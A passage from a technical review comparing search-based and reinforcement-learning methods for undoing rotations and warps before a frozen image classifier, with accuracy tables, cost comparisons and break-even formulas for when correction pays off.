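Searching by logit energy achieved almost nothing and did worse than simple averaging. Searching the same candidates by distance added nearly 13 points. This is probably because a logit can grow without limit in a direction that training images never reach, while a distance grows as soon as any feature becomes unusual. Suppose each picture has two features, familiar 7s lie near (3, 1), and the logit for "7" is the first feature. A version at (3.2, 1.1) has a logit of 3.2 and a distance of 0.2 from (3, 1). A version at (9, 6) has a logit of 9 and a distance of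 7.8. A search by logit would choose the second version, even though it is much further from the familiar 7s, while a search by distance would choose the first.

Lindner and colleagues describe their method as treating the classifier as a black box, but this is true only of scores computed from its outputs. The search by distance needed the classifier's inner features for about 86,000 ImageNet pictures. A customer of a commercial service has neither the features nor the pictures, and would have to compute the distances with another network, much as FoCal relies on CLIP.

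### Nine searches, and the trouble with the minimum

Lindner and colleagues also compared nine searches, each with a budget of 60 evaluations per image, where a gradient step counts as two. Random search spreads its warps evenly over the range and keeps the best. Coordinate descent resembles ITS but keeps only one candidate, and its weighted form spends more of the budget on the first warp, usually rotation. Local refinement takes the two best of 46 random warps and improves each with three gradient steps.

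For each search, they measured accuracy and how close the result came to the lowest known score:

$$\frac{S(\text{found}) - S(\text{lowest})}{S(\text{highest}) - S(\text{lowest})}$$

This is 0 for the best version that any search found and 1 for the worst. The table gives five of the nine searches, with accuracy first and this distance second. (The headings for MNIST and EMNIST appear to be the wrong way round in the source table, so the labels here match the accuracies in the other experiments.)

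| Search | MNIST | EMNIST | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.0%, 0.46 | 57.4%, 0.56 | 21.1%, 0.47 |
| Random with local refinement | 88.0%, 0.27 | 59.9%, 0.36 | not tested |
| ITS | 83.6%, 0.34 | 55.7%, 0.44 | 25.3%, 0.34 |
| Weighted coordinate descent | 82.6%, 0.24 | 56.0%, 0.32 | 26.1%, 0.36 |
| The same, evenly spaced | 83.0%, 0.22 | 57.0%, 0.30 | 28.7%, 0.69 |

On MNIST, the last search came much closer to the minimum score than random search did, but its accuracy was 4 points lower. On sketches, it ended furthest from the minimum but was the most accurate. Both results are odd if a lower score means a more readable picture.

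One explanation is over-optimisation. The score is a proxy, and a few versions of an image have a very low score but are assigned the wrong class. A thorough search is more likely to find them. The same selection effect makes it risky to choose the most confident version.

Lindner and colleagues provide some independent evidence for this. They let simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse version to escape a local minimum, go beyond the range of the actual distortions, and accuracy fell. With 480 evaluations instead of 60, the gap nearly closed for a distance score but stayed large for logit energy. If the wider range had only spread the samples too thinly, the larger budget should have helped both. Logit energy is probably also low for some extreme warps that make the image unreadable.

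The table also has a more ordinary explanation. Accuracy depends on getting roughly the right pose, while the score also improves with precision. With ten digits, for example, random search might leave nine nearly upright, at a distance of 0.4 each, and fail on one, at 0.9. Coordinate descent might make eight exactly upright, at 0.1 each, and leave two in a wrong pose, at 0.6 each. Coordinate descent would then have the lower average distance, 0.20 against 0.45, but get one more digit wrong, even though no wrong version has a lower score than the right one. Coordinate descent is prone to leaving digits in a wrong pose because it sets the rotation before it has removed the shear.

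The figures are also averages over three scores, including logit energy, so a search could appear good at minimising them mainly because it minimised the least useful one.

Local refinement is the best evidence against over-optimisation here. It started from the results of random search and lowered the score further, and accuracy rose on both MNIST and EMNIST. TIED also improved with more computation. On affine digits with logit energy, its accuracy rose from 75.45% with its smallest budget to 83.78% with its largest. Over-optimisation should eventually lower accuracy, so neither search had reached that point.

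Lindner and colleagues made the distortions themselves, so they could separate the two explanations by undoing each distortion exactly and comparing the restored picture's score with that of the version the search chose. If a misread version has the lower score, the score is at fault, but if the restored picture does, the search failed to find it. They don't report how often each happens.

### Training a score instead of an agent

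Their study includes a method halfway between a search and an agent. They trained a second network to predict whether the frozen classifier would classify a version of an image correctly, then searched for the version with the best prediction. Like REST, this method needs labelled, warped images, but it doesn't need an agent or episodes.

Training the network just to tell original pictures from warped ones gives narrow dips around the exact original pose, which are hard for a search to find. The network can also rely on the slight blur that warping leaves instead of on the pose, so Lindner and colleagues added small warps and random blur to the originals.

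The table shows accuracy on distorted test images. The last column is for a classifier that trained on such images, so it isn't frozen.

| Collection | Search, untrained score | Search, trained score | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.8% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| EMNIST | 56.1% | 75.6% | 82.1% |
| Sketches | 28.1% | 31.2% | 40.7% |
| 3D shapes | 59.6% | 68.2% | 83.9% |

Training the score added 8 points on MNIST and almost 20 on EMNIST. Some of that gain may come from more evaluations, since the scoring network was smaller and could make three or four times as many with similar computation. Even so, a search seems able to get much of the benefit that an agent gets from labels, if the labels are used to train the score. Retraining the classifier still gave the best results on every dataset, though it isn't always possible.

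### The cost to clean pictures

When Lindner and colleagues warped every picture using the best untrained score, accuracy was 95.1% on undistorted MNIST digits and 64.4% on undistorted EMNIST characters. The retrained classifiers reached 99.2% and 83.2% on the same images. FoCal similarly lost 8.9 points with a ResNet-50, and REST's loss is still unknown.

Rearranging the break-even formula for REST shows how common distorted pictures must be for correction to pay. If correction gains $g$ points on distorted pictures and loses $d$ on clean ones, the distorted share $f$ must satisfy

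$$f > \frac{d}{d+g}$$

For FoCal with the ResNet-50, the loss on upright pictures is $d = 73.3 - 64.4 = 8.9$ points and the gain on rotated ones is $g = 62.4 - 49.0 = 13.4$ points. Correction therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than 8.9/22.3, or 40%, of the pictures are rotated. The true threshold is about 35%, because one in eight of the test's random rotations is by zero degrees, so the test understates the gain. With CLIP as the classifier, the threshold is 22% before that adjustment. Few cameras produce so many tilted pictures, so this kind of correction needs a way to leave upright pictures unchanged.

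The two gates of Lindner and colleagues do this. Together they amount to

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} g^*\cdot x & \text{if } S(x) > \tau \text{ and } S(g^*\cdot x) < S(x) \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first condition is the selection gate, with a threshold $\tau$ that the designer sets on held-out images with similar distortions. The second is the acceptance gate; SuperStAR's stopping rules do a similar job for a whole batch. The acceptance gate alone does little, since it has the same effect as including "no change" among the warps. It still accepts a wrong version of a clean image if that version has a lower score than the original.

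A stricter gate accepts a version only if it lowers the score by a margin, such as a tenth of the score's usual range. This gave a better balance on sketches but lowered peak accuracy on distorted ones. The vision transformer also needed the margin on SI-Score, though the gate's task may have been easy there because the pasted backgrounds alone make those pictures look unusual.

The effect of a gate on the break-even point depends on which upright pictures it flags by mistake. Singhal and colleagues report a preliminary gate that compares a picture with its two quarter turns and tells upright pictures from rotated ones 95% of the time. If it makes errors equally often in both directions, it would catch 95% of the rotated pictures, for a gain of about 15.8 points with the ResNet-50, and wrongly flag 5% of the upright ones. If those upright pictures suffer only the average loss, $d$ falls to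 0.4 and correction gives a net benefit once about 3% of all pictures are rotated. But the gate uses the same score as the search, so it will tend to flag the upright pictures that the search would spoil. If all the wrongly flagged pictures end up misread, $d$ is 5 and the threshold is 24%.

Other systems learn to recognise unusual poses. *RECON*, by Urbano, Romero and colleagues (2026), estimates without labels which poses are normal for each picture, and uses this to detect and correct unusual ones. That could help where a single range of normal poses for all pictures is too crude, for example because a coin can appear at any angle but a 6 can't.

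Lindner and colleagues also tried a gate with no image correction, which sent unusual EMNIST characters to a second classifier trained on distorted images and left the rest to the original. This worked better than searching over transformations with the trained score. Someone who can train a second classifier gets the benefit of retraining and keeps the original for ordinary images.

### What each picture costs

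REST's main advantage over a search is speed once trained, because its agent predicts a warp for each image instead of finding one by trial and error.

| Method | Work for each picture | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| REST | 1.3 queries for rotations, 3 for all four warps | Train an agent on labelled, warped pictures |
| Lindner and colleagues | 17 evaluations for rotations, 60 for combined warps | Store training features |
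| ITS, three survivors | 119 versions, each scored with up to 50 dropout runs | None |
| FoCal | 8 versions for rotations, 35 for colour, then one query | None |
| TIED, logit energy | 6,400 gradient evaluations | None |

The figure for TIED comes from 64 draws, 50 steps and two variations at each step. TIED has to pass gradients through the classifier, so it can't work with a black box that returns only logits.

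On a user's own computer, the difference may not matter. With a small network and a modern graphics card, random search with refinement took about 0.12 seconds for 128 digits, or about 1 millisecond each. Methods that can't try many warps at once are slower. In tests by Kim, Kaba and colleagues on 10,000 affine-transformed digits with logit energy, ITS took 12 minutes, TIED took 37 minutes and Bayesian optimisation took 7 hours.

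At Clarifai's price, the agent's three queries cost about 1 cent per picture, and a search's 60 queries cost 19 cents. One pass through REST's training set with all four warps costs about $1,380, so the agent would have to process roughly 7,600 pictures to recover that cost. Training takes more than one pass, which raises the break-even number in proportion. FoCal avoids both the training fees and the repeated query fees because CLIP runs on the user's computer and the service classifies only the final version.

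Training also limits the agent to one family of warps. To add perspective warps to REST, a designer would have to extend the warp module and retrain the agent. A search needs only the new warp and a range of values to try, though adding parameters means more evaluations or a coarser search.

### Has anyone compared the two directly?

No published study appears to have tested a reinforcement learning agent and a search on the same frozen classifier with the same distortions. Results from separate papers don't show which works better. REST's agent reached 93.2% accuracy on digits that were rotated, scaled and sheared, and the search by Lindner and colleagues reached 89.8% with the same kinds of distortion and no training on distorted digits. But REST's digits were rotated by 20 to 50 degrees, while those in the search study could be rotated by any angle.

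The closest available evidence is a comparison by Singhal and colleagues with PRLC, a network that learns from examples to turn pictures upright. They used eight possible rotations and the classifiers trained for PRLC.

| Rotated pictures, ResNet-50 | PRLC | FoCal |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.8% | 82.2% |
| STL-10 | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| ImageNet (ordinary classifier) | 59.2% | 62.4% |

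FoCal was slightly better than PRLC on the three datasets that PRLC was trained on. Its lead was larger on ImageNet, where PRLC relied on its training on STL-10. So a search can match a trained corrector on simple rotations, at least when the candidates are scored by a model trained on a vast number of photographs. However, PRLC predicts a single rotation and, unlike REST's agent, isn't trained to correct its own mistakes.

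An agent may still do better than a search where the score is misleading, because a reward based on labels trains it to avoid warps that lead to wrong answers. A search with an untrained score picks the best-scoring warp it finds within the range the designer sets, even if that warp leads to a wrong answer.

An agent could also propose the first warp, and a local search could then refine it in a few steps. If the agent's first guess is usually close, this would need far fewer than 60 evaluations, and the search would be less likely to end on a warp that has a low score but gives the wrong answer.
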